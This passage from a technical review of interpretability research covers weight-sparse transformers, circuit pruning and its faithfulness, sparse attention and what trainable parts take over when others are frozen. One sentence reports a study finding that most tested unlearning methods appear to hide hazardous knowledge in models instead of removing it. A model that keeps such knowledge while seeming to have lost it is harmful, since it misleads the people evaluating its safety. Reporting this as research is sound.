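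The 2.9 per cent rise in loss, which Tigges and colleagues call modest, may be larger than it sounds. In the SoLU experiments, a difference of about 0.01 in loss corresponded to about 5 per cent of a model's size. If the same conversion applied here and the loss were about 2, a rise of 2.9 per cent would be like making the model a quarter smaller. This comparison is very rough because the models have little in common. Part of the rise may also come from the sudden change, to which the model had no chance to adapt. Even so, the result doesn't justify treating weak activations as noise.

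Other models depend on a larger share of their neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token if loss could rise by the same 2.9 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so a person would have far more active neurons to explain.

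These 2026 studies used models that weren't trained to have readable neurons, so the findings may not carry over to networks with a penalty on activity. When Elhage and colleagues tried to make strong activations readable, they lost confidence in them as a guide to weak ones. Training can also hide information in models whose neurons are fairly readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study of open models, reports that most of the methods tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

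## Do sparse connections make the whole computation readable?

A network trained with a penalty on activity can still connect each neuron to thousands of others, so even a readable neuron may be hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI constrained the connections instead. They trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels (single entries) of the residual stream. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse, but says it has a "terrible cost" in training.

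### What the training constrains

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, most with eight layers and 2,048 channels. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The optimiser still updated the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if its next update was large enough.

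| Part of the model | Constraint | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases, including embeddings | Few may be nonzero | Their size and position |
| Neurons, queries, keys, values, and what layers read and write | About a quarter may be active at once | The strength of each active value |
| Residual stream | None directly | Every channel can hold a value |
| Attention pattern | None directly | How many earlier tokens a head reads |
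| Bigram table | None | One number for every pair of tokens |

The bigram table adds a score to each possible next token that depends only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store how often one token follows another. They deliberately moved this computation into the table, which is fairly harmless because the table is easy to read and can't use anything earlier in the text.

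Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Larger models improve this trade-off, although Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### How pruning extracts a circuit

A sparse model still contains far too many connections to read at once, so the researchers looked for the part responsible for one task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they followed the same procedure:

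1. Give every node an on-off switch. A node is one neuron, one query, key or value channel, or one residual channel that a layer reads or writes.
2. Fix each node that is switched off at its average activation over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The model's weights don't change.
4. Keep just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct answer.

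The circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Part of this reduction is automatic, as in Zhang's pruned vision models, because any two nodes in a sparse model are less likely to be connected.

Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, switching off only the circuit. Performance on the task collapsed, which is evidence against a complete spare copy elsewhere in the model.

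#### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit closes a string in Python code. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive whenever a single or double quotation mark opens a string. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the final position attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as a value, so it copies the type of mark to the final position. This makes the model favour a closing mark of the same type.

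The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter on other text, so a complete account of how the circuit performs its task does not fully explain what these neurons and channels do.

Gao and colleagues' diagram of a circuit for counting nested brackets leaves out most of the circuit's connections. It shows the main path, which has six channels with 283 connections, but omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 connections. Some of the omitted attention channels do nearly the same job as the layer before them and amplify its signal. After checking that the two signals were almost interchangeable, the researchers removed these channels and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. They acknowledge that rescaling can hide superposition if used carelessly.

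The same circuit represents nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. When given long nested lists, the complete, unpruned model did start to close them incorrectly, as did similarly capable dense models. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a low task loss, because nobody had selected the circuit to reproduce that failure.

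To connect sparse circuits to ordinary models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate activations to and from a dense model. When they changed a quotation-type channel in a sparse model and translated the change into its dense partner, the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. Changing a second channel, related to when a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples show that some features correspond between the models, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit.

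### Does the circuit do what the model does?

A circuit is faithful if it works the way the full model does. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful. A strict test would replace every supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, and this was much harder for their circuits to pass than a test that replaces each node with its average. But the researchers argue that replacing nodes with unnatural averages should usually hurt a circuit's performance, so it is unlikely to make a model seem more interpretable than it is.

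In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found cases where pruning did that. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories and repeated the circuit extraction. On two tasks, matching a pronoun to a name and a simplified version of GPT-2's naming task, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. Drori counted nodes instead of connections, so having fewer connections did not guarantee this result. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

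Drori then tested whether the circuits matched the models they came from.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task the model had never learned, in which sentences with a male name should continue with "is" and those with a female name with "when", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95 per cent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes, so the nonsense task was only a little harder.

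Pruning can create such a circuit without changing any weights if the full model contains contributions that cancel. Suppose one node adds 3 to the logit for "when" after a female name and another subtracts 3. The full model has no preference for "when", but deleting only the second node creates one. Patrawala and colleagues found that many layers partly cancel their predecessors, so there may be many such pairs for pruning to separate.

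In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name when the model chooses a pronoun. The pruned circuit contains none of this head's queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value channels are active almost only on names. Anyone reading the circuit would therefore miss how the full model finds the name.

Some nodes took on new roles after pruning. One node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the pruned circuit, a third node's activation at the final position indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model it didn't depend on that name.

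**Different behaviour on new sentences.** In the simplified naming task, the final pronoun refers to the first of two people. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two had different genders, where two rules give the same answer:

| Sentence | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | her | her |
| "when leo was at the house, alex hugged" | him | her |

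The full model was right 89 per cent of the time on sentences like the first and 81 per cent on sentences like the second, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when the genders matched. The second rule may have had a minor influence on the full model's output, and pruning may then have isolated it.

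#### The part played by normalisation

So few nodes can be enough partly because LayerNorm amplifies what remains after a deletion. A few nodes that each pushed weakly towards the right answer can therefore produce a confident prediction. When Drori fixed the normalisation factors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Fixing the factors did not make circuits reliably faithful. On sentences with matching genders, it improved the circuits' answers in one sparse model and worsened them in another. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs.

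Circuit extraction switches off nearly the whole network at once. The remaining nodes can then produce the answer in a new way, because normalisation changes and the nodes that opposed them are gone. These same effects cause compensation after a single ablation. The extracted circuit may therefore show what its nodes can do alone rather than what they do in the intact model.

#### How far the criticism reaches

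Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already found that small changes in the ablation method strongly affect measures of a circuit's faithfulness. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name.

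The results therefore mean that a small circuit with a low task loss needs further evidence, such as the failure on long lists that Gao and colleagues predicted. They don't show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong. Drori points out that they also don't count against sparse training itself, since the fault lies in the pruning method.

One person who replied to Drori, apparently from the original team because they mention "our experiments", called the evidence of changed roles very crisp. They were surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, and wanted to see models trained without LayerNorm. Another commenter objected that finding a useful circuit by search doesn't prove that its parts had no such purpose, and compared this to the result that random networks contain subnetworks that train well. They withdrew the objection after being reminded that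 those subnetworks are trained, whereas Drori was citing work on networks whose random weights never change.

A researcher working on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components, reported similar problems there and proposed a stricter test. After someone chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary looks for the combination of other nodes that does the most damage when switched off. If two deleted nodes cancel each other, the adversary can restore one without the other and expose the dependence. The adversary needs limits, because it can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

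In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) built this test into a decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model. They require the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of supposedly unimportant components is fully or partly removed. A forum post of the same title says their experience casts some doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. Drori suggested finding a pruning method that passes a good test of faithfulness and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. No published study appears to have done this yet.

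### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than circuits. They asked when a single weight matters anywhere in text like the model's training data. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and the dense Pythia-70m.

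For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at the rule, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, restored it only where the rule held, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They call this share the recovery. Restoring the weight only where the rule did not hold gives the inverse, which should be low. The score is

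min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the rule holds cuts the increase to 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else instead cuts the increase only to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. Because a rule that is always true explains nothing, a rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions.

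The strictest version of the test scored each rule on ten new samples of text and required a result reliably above the pass mark and clear of chance:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

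An earlier summary, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These figures match the results of the test on a single new sample, which is much more favourable to the dense models.

Drori's two models give the most informative comparison because they learned from the same stories. About six times as many weights passed the strict test in the sparse model as in the other. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effects passed. The four models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules, although the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points.

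This is evidence about the full model, so Drori's criticism of pruning doesn't apply to it. But about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model had no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have a reliable explanation if the zeros are counted. In a model where 99 per cent of weights are zero, that would be true even if none of the nonzero weights could be explained.

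Their rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The rules also rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none includes information such as whether a token is inside an open string, so some failures may reflect the limits of the rules. Removing one weight at a time can also miss a weight's role when a second path shares that role, as in the bracket-counting circuit.

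### Sparse attention in an existing model

Training a sparse model from scratch takes too much compute for large systems. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead continued training existing models with a penalty on attention links. A link is one token position reading from another through one attention head.

Ordinary attention gives every earlier position at least a tiny weight. Draye and colleagues added a gate that can close a link completely. If qᵢ is the query at position i and kⱼ the key at position j, the gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The head's output becomes

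[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V,

where A contains a 1 for each open gate and a 0 for each closed one, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and d is the length of a key. The penalty is the expected number of open gates.

They did not fix the strength of the penalty in advance. They set a target loss τ and minimised

expected open links + λ(loss − τ),

raising λ when the loss was above the target and lowering it when the loss was below. The method therefore keeps deleting links until the model's predictions would become worse than the researchers allow.

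| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, which allowed perplexity to rise by about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo. On a 64-token text, keeping 0.22 per cent of links leaves an average GPT-2 head with only about five links in total, or about nine if the percentage also counts impossible links to later tokens.

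The remaining attention was easier to trace. Reproducing 90 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying task took 61 heads in the original model and nine in the sparse one. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Draye and colleagues ranked components by their individual effects instead of searching for the best combination, which leaves less room for the kind of accident Drori found. Still, they switched off all the other components together, replacing them with either zero or their average, and for each model they reported whichever replacement gave the smaller circuit.

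They also traced features through the attention links using cross-layer transcoders, which approximate MLP layers with sparse features. The sparse model needed about one-sixteenth as many links to explain a typical connection between features. This evidence depends on the transcoders being accurate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose computation is known, the transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps.

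Closed links can have a small influence because this formula applies the gates after the softmax has divided attention among all positions. Suppose a head has one open link with a scaled score of 1 and one closed link with a scaled score of −1. The open link's weight is 0.88. If the closed link's score falls to −3 while its gate stays closed, the open link's weight rises to 0.98. The transcoder analysis assigns closed links no influence because it holds the attention weights fixed.

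#### Who took over the work?

The MLP layers could have taken over work from the deleted links, since Draye and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights and added trainable matrices to both the attention and MLP layers of OLMo. They did not measure whether this happened. An MLP layer can't fetch information from another position, but it can make better predictions from the information already at its own position, or extract more from the information a remaining link brings in.

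There is some evidence that the remaining links changed their roles. Only about 5 to 10 per cent of the links in a sparse GPT-2 head were among the strongest links of the same head in the original model, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. The most important heads for two tasks overlapped by 40 to 50 per cent between the two models. Draye and colleagues conclude that the model reorganised its computation instead of just losing unimportant links. But they did not compare it with a dense model trained for the same 1.2 million extra steps, only with the original GPT-2.

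Many of the deleted links may also have carried little useful information. In the original GPT-2, heads in the later layers put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. In the sparse model, this pattern almost disappears from the sixth layer onwards. Heads often attend to the first token when there is nothing useful to attend to, and a gate that can close makes this unnecessary.

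Repeating the experiment with the MLP layers frozen would directly test their role. If the model then needed many more links to reach the same loss, changes in the MLP layers must have replaced some links in the original experiment.

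## What do the trainable parts take over when others are frozen?

Freezing gives an experimenter firmer control than the constraints discussed so far, because anything the network learns afterwards has to be stored in the weights that still train. But the frozen part still reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so the trainable parts can learn to use its output or change its input.

What the trainable parts take over depends largely on when the other parts are frozen. If a part is frozen at its random starting values, it hasn't learned any function, so the rest of the network has to learn the task with that part fixed. A part frozen after pretraining already has learned functions, which engineers usually want to keep.

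### Induction heads with random queries and keys

Induction heads, which complete repeated patterns such as A B C A B, are a good test of the first situation. Each relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer to mark C as coming after B. The induction head's query at the final B then matches that mark, so the head attends to C and copies it to the output (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026, *What Survives the Reset*).

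To find induction heads, researchers feed a model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. For each token in the copy, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that came next in the original. With 128 tokens, an untrained head scores about 0.006, and Fittschen and colleagues count any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head.

Both heads use queries and keys to attend to the right position, so we might expect a model with random, untrainable queries and keys to fail. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary transformer with three variants. The first has its query and key matrices frozen at their random starting values, and the second has its MLP layers frozen. The third has a fixed random attention pattern, so each position always reads from the others in the same proportions,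 whatever the text.

In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and has to give its value. In the memorisation task, small models learn about 262,000 random associations.

| Frozen at random | Retrieval | Log perplexity, FineWeb-Edu | Memorisation | Bits stored per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 3.05 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Queries and keys | 97% | 3.16 | 69% | 2.25 |
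| MLP layers | 100% | Not reported | 19% | 1.13 |
| Whole attention pattern | 11% | 4.08 | 67% | 2.18 |

With random, frozen query and key weights, the model still retrieved the right value 97 per cent of the time. Its attention patterns show a previous-token head followed by an induction head. It also predicted web text almost as well as the ordinary model (a perplexity of about 24 compared with 21). But the gap was wider on Wikipedia articles (22 compared with 16), and its retrieval accuracy began to fall at shorter list lengths than the ordinary model's.

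Fixing the whole attention pattern did far more damage. The model scored 11 per cent on retrieval, which suggests it could hardly retrieve at all, since picking at random from the values in the prompt would score about 13 per cent. Its perplexity on web text was about 59. The MLP layers were trainable but couldn't compensate, because the position to read from depends on the text, and a fixed pattern can't adjust to it.

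The same model did as well as the ordinary one at adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance and judging whether a review is positive. Dong and colleagues suggest that a fixed random pattern could be used to test whether a task needs attention that adapts to the input. Adding more heads, each with its own random pattern, helped on some tasks, which they attribute to the MLP layers having more mixtures to select from.

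### How trained parts steer a frozen head

Leaving out position and scaling, the score that decides how strongly position i attends to position j is

score = hᵢᵀ M hⱼ, with M = W_Qᵀ W_K,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors the head reads from the stream, and W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. Freezing the two matrices fixes M but not the vectors. As an illustration, let M have the rows (0.2, 1.0) and (−0.5, 0.3), and let the current token's vector be (1, 0). An earlier position with the vector (0.2, 1.0) then scores 1.04, and one with the vector (1, −0.2) scores 0. If an earlier layer learns to write the first vector at the right position and the second everywhere else, it controls where the frozen head reads.

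In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every layer of a two-layer transformer at random values and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns the final vectors into predictions. The model solved a similar retrieval task perfectly, with attention patterns like those of induction heads. It also scored 100 per cent when they trained only the embeddings, but 17.7 per cent when they trained only the unembedding. Its success therefore depended on training the input to the frozen layers, rather than how the model interpreted their output.

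Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. Training finds a small set of directions in which the random network already does something close to the required computation. A wide network has more such directions to choose from. On addition with a fixed modulus, a frozen network scored 100 per cent at width 1,024 but only 1.3 per cent at width 16. A fully trained network of width 16 scored 97.2 per cent.

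This kind of steering works less well in deeper networks. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings and unembedding on decimal addition, accuracy fell from 100 per cent with two layers to about 23 per cent with eight. They attribute the fall to the frozen layers making different tokens' vectors increasingly similar, which leaves the embeddings less control over the inputs to later layers.

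To test how trained heads depend on their input, Fittschen and colleagues set the output of the first MLP layer to zero without changing any weights in the attention heads. A previous-token head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.03. Replacing the MLP layer's output with its average restored both. A previous-token head has to attend by position regardless of content. It can do this by reading a constant vector present at every position, which the MLP layer supplied in this model.

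These results show relocation only in a limited sense. In Dong and colleagues' model, the frozen attention heads still compare tokens and determine where to read, but the learning has moved to other parts of the model. An ordinary model can adapt its query and key matrices to the vectors in the residual stream. Because those matrices are frozen here, training has to adapt the vectors to them instead. The frozen matrices contain only random numbers, so studying them alone would not reveal what the heads do. Zhong and Andreas similarly conclude that inspecting weight matrices without also examining the model's behaviour on real data may be fundamentally limited.

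Fittschen and colleagues found that new embeddings can also adapt to heads that already work. They trained a model on English, reset its embeddings, unembedding and tokenizer, and trained it again with three different seeds. The induction heads ended up in nearly the same places, with an average overlap of 0.83 between runs. Three runs from one random starting network had no induction heads in common. Nothing was frozen, so the old heads could have changed too, but reusing them was evidently easier than building new ones.

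### What attention cannot store

Memorisation gives a different picture from retrieval. The model with frozen MLP layers retrieved perfectly but memorised only 19 per cent of the associations. Part of the reason is that freezing the MLP layers halved the number of trainable weights. But each remaining weight also stored much less, 1.13 bits compared with 2.98 in the ordinary model. The attention weights and embeddings therefore took over only a small part of the MLP layers' storage. (A sentence in Dong and colleagues' text swaps the results for frozen MLP layers and frozen queries and keys. The figures in the table above agree with the accuracies and weight counts.)

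Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8 per cent of the trainable weights but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers and attention work together to memorise. The drop in accuracy also depends on spare capacity. Larger models memorised everything with either random queries and keys or a fixed attention pattern.

Zhong and Andreas's frozen network did worst of all, memorising 4.5 per cent of a set of random associations, compared with 80.5 per cent for a fully trained network of the same width. Each answer depended on a pair of numbers, but the embeddings could store information only about single numbers. A random network won't already contain hundreds of thousands of arbitrary facts, although it may happen to contain something close to an induction head.

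### Attention and MLP layers in translation

In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) ran earlier freezing experiments on Turkish-to-English translation models. Freezing either the attention layers or the MLP layers at random values lowered the BLEU score by at most 2 points from 24.3. Freezing both lowered it to 4.4. Bogoychev inferred that each kind of layer can largely take over the other's role.

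The best evidence for this comes from models in which one kind of layer was smaller:

| Model | Nothing frozen | Attention frozen | MLP layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 24.3 | 22.3 | 23.2 |
| MLP layers a quarter as wide | 23.2 | 20.1 | 23.0 |
| Queries and keys an eighth as wide | 23.4 | 22.1 | 20.4 |

Freezing attention reduced performance by 2.0 points in the full-size model and by 3.1 points when the MLP layers were narrow. Freezing the MLP layers reduced it by 1.1 points in the full-size model and by 3.0 points when the queries and keys were narrow. This is consistent with the trainable part compensating by learning more, since a smaller part has less capacity to do so.

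However, these are only translation scores, and Bogoychev did not look for individual functions inside the models. MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so they can't have replaced attention completely. When Bogoychev replaced the frozen attention's random matrices with diagonal ones, which do little more than copy their input, the score fell from 22.3 to 19.4. This suggests that the trained layers had learned to use the mixtures of words that the random attention supplied.

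The effect of freezing each part also depends on the task. In a language model, freezing the attention or MLP layers raised perplexity from 37 to about 50, but freezing the embeddings raised it to 118. In translation, freezing the embeddings lowered BLEU by only 1.7 points.

### Training only the normalisation

In the most extreme of these experiments, *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020), everything in an image network except BatchNorm was frozen at random values. BatchNorm, which many image networks use, standardises each feature across a batch of images, multiplies it by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. In a 110-layer network, γ and β made up 0.48 per cent of the weights. Training only these, the network classified 69.5 per cent of test images correctly in a ten-class task, compared with 93.3 per cent when fully trained and 10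 per cent for guessing. An 866-layer network trained the same way reached 82 per cent, as it had many more random features to use.

Accuracy depends on where these parameters are in the network as well as how many there are. When Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of γ and β, accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower. An ordinary weight adjusts only one input to a feature, whereas γ and β control the whole feature.

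In the 110-layer network, training pushed γ almost to zero for 27 per cent of features when the other weights were frozen, compared with 4 per cent when every weight could train. Setting those γ values to exactly zero did not change the accuracy, so the network had learned partly by switching off random features that didn't help. The trainable parameters could select and weight features but not create new ones, which may be why the fully trained network was still much more accurate.

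This method can also fail. *Partial transfusion* (2021) describes an image network with random weights in which training the BatchNorm parameters failed on some datasets, because most of the network's outputs were stuck at their limits, which blocked the training signal. The network did learn once its BatchNorm layers re-standardised their activations during training.

### Freezing one part midway through training

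In the experiments described so far, the frozen part had never learned anything. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead froze layers partway through learning a function. Their models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary and so need less computation than attention layers. Both kinds of layer can learn to retrieve information from earlier in the text.

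They trained small models with two layers of each kind to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank tokens. To measure how much a layer contributed to retrieval, they ran the model on two inputs that differed only in the digit to be copied. They then replaced the layer's output at the final position on one input with its output on the other, and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct digit fell.

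When no layers were frozen, the recurrent layers learned to retrieve first and the attention layers contributed little. When Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers partway through training, the attention layers' contribution immediately rose sharply. The attention layers' gradients gradually grew to about ten times their size in an unfrozen model.

Their explanation is that whichever layer learns first leaves little error for the others to learn from, as in Kleinman and colleagues' equations for two linear paths. When the recurrent layers are frozen, attention can correct the error that remains.

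The effect of unfreezing the recurrent layers after 50 steps depended on when the freeze began. If it began before about step 125, attention kept its lead and became better at retrieval than if the recurrent layers had stayed frozen. If it began later, the recurrent layers overtook attention again, and attention's contribution fell.

This is better evidence of relocation than the translation scores, because Shen and colleagues measured the same function in each kind of layer and compared the results with an unfrozen model. But the frozen recurrent layers kept whatever ability they already had, and attention took over only the retrieval they would otherwise have gone on to learn.

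Shen and colleagues then used the effect deliberately by freezing the recurrent layers of language models early in pretraining, so that attention would learn long-distance retrieval first. The resulting models, which had up to a billion parameters, had lower loss and did better on a range of retrieval tests. Freezing layers in this way sets in advance where a function will develop, as do methods that mask gradients to place a capability in chosen weights.

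### Frozen neurons with changed inputs

Aguilar shows that freezing weights after pretraining may not be enough to preserve what a network has learned. The clearest test used VGG-8, an image network without skip connections, which was trained to classify photographs and then to recognise digits. Aguilar froze 70 per cent of its units during the digit training. In some runs, Aguilar also cut every connection from a trainable unit into a frozen one, but kept the connections in the other direction. The table shows accuracy on the original photographs after the digit training.

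| Frozen units | Incoming paths cut | Incoming paths open |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for their large contributions | 57.3% | 5.6% |
| Chosen at random | 8.7% | 7.0% |

All four versions learned the digits about equally well, with around 81 per cent accuracy. The frozen weights were equally fixed in both columns, so stopping the changed signals from reaching them saved the old ability in the first row. But cutting connections also does damage. If the frozen units are chosen at random, many of the signals they need come from units outside the selection, and the cut removes those signals too.

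Aguilar trained only the BatchNorm parameters of a pretrained network on the new task. Accuracy on the photographs was 6.1 per cent afterwards, compared with 62.8 per cent after training only a new output layer. Rescaling features, which was enough to make a random network useful in Frankle and colleagues' experiment, was also enough to make a trained network lose most of its accuracy on the photographs.

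Incoming paths are harder to cut in a transformer, because every layer reads from the shared residual stream. Aguilar taught the language model Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts over 40 passes through the training data, at a learning rate high enough to damage its old skills. Old-task accuracy is the model's lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25.

| Weights frozen during fine-tuning | Old-task accuracy | Invented facts learned |
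|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.577 | – |
| None | 0.263 | 98.8% |
| All attention weights | 0.356 | 99.0% |
| Attention and a random 35% of MLP weights | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| Attention and a selected 35% of MLP weights | 0.502 | 99.0% |

Full fine-tuning reduced performance on the old skills almost to chance. Freezing attention preserved about a third of the original above-chance score, and also freezing the selected MLP weights preserved about three quarters.

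#### Where the changes came from

Aguilar also measured how the inputs to frozen neurons changed. The input to an MLP neuron in layer ℓ, before its activation function, is

a = s · ⟨w ⊙ g, h⟩, with h = e + (A₁ + M₁) + … + (A_{ℓ−1} + M_{ℓ−1}) + A_ℓ.

Here w is the neuron's fixed weights, g and s come from normalisation, e is the token's embedding, and each A and M is the output of an attention or MLP layer. Freezing w leaves every other term free to change. In a model with some of its MLP neurons frozen, attention accounted for 49 per cent of the change in the frozen neurons' inputs, trainable MLP neurons for 27 per cent, and normalisation for almost none. Another 24 per cent came from other frozen neurons, whose outputs changed because their own inputs had changed.

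The rule for selecting MLP weights follows from the same idea. Changing the weight between input j and neuron i by a small amount δ changes the neuron's input by δxⱼ, where xⱼ is the activity of input j. Aguilar therefore scored each weight by

rᵢ² · E[xⱼ²],

where E is an average over sample text and rᵢ measures how strongly the neuron affects what follows. A high score means that training this weight would disturb the network a lot. It doesn't mean that the weight stores an old skill. In fact, the selection worked just as well when Aguilar calculated the scores from random tokens instead of English text, preserving an accuracy of 0.503 compared with 0.500. A method that located the old skills would presumably have needed text that used them.

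#### Why this is not relocation

The fall in old-task accuracy shows that the network lost abilities or could no longer use them. An ability has relocated only if the network still has it and a different part now performs it. After full fine-tuning, accuracy on the old tasks was barely better than guessing, so there was little left that could have moved. Where freezing preserved the old abilities, the simplest explanation is that the original parts kept performing them and were disturbed less.

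Changes in a frozen neuron's inputs can still mislead someone who examines it. For example, a neuron might subtract its second input from its first and output the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Before fine-tuning, German text produces the inputs (2, 0), so the neuron outputs 2. If fine-tuning makes an earlier layer add (0, 2) to the stream for German text, the inputs become (2, 2) and the neuron outputs 0. A researcher who labelled the neuron "German" before fine-tuning, and afterwards checked only that its weights were the same, would wrongly keep the label.

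The invented facts are more likely to have moved. The model learned about 99 per cent of them whether or not attention was trainable, so the other weights could store them alone. But Aguilar did not measure where the facts were stored after full fine-tuning. They may have been in the MLP layers then too, in which case freezing attention did not move them.

Trainable parts can also feed into frozen layers without doing much damage. When Aguilar taught a vision transformer to recognise three-dimensional shapes, full fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on images from 0.728 to 0.025. Freezing all the original layers and adding 10 per cent more MLP neurons kept the accuracy at 0.725, and the model learned the shapes about as well. The new neurons' output reached the frozen layers through the residual stream, but evidently did little to disturb how they processed images.

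To distinguish changed inputs from relocated computation, a researcher could run the fine-tuned model on old tasks while giving the frozen neurons their inputs from before fine-tuning. If this restored lost skills, the frozen neurons could still perform their part and had only been receiving the wrong inputs. If the model had the skills without this change, ablating the frozen neurons would show whether it still depended on them.

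## Do modularity penalties separate functions?

Researchers who penalize connections between groups of neurons hope that each group will do a separate job, so that a person can study one group at a time.

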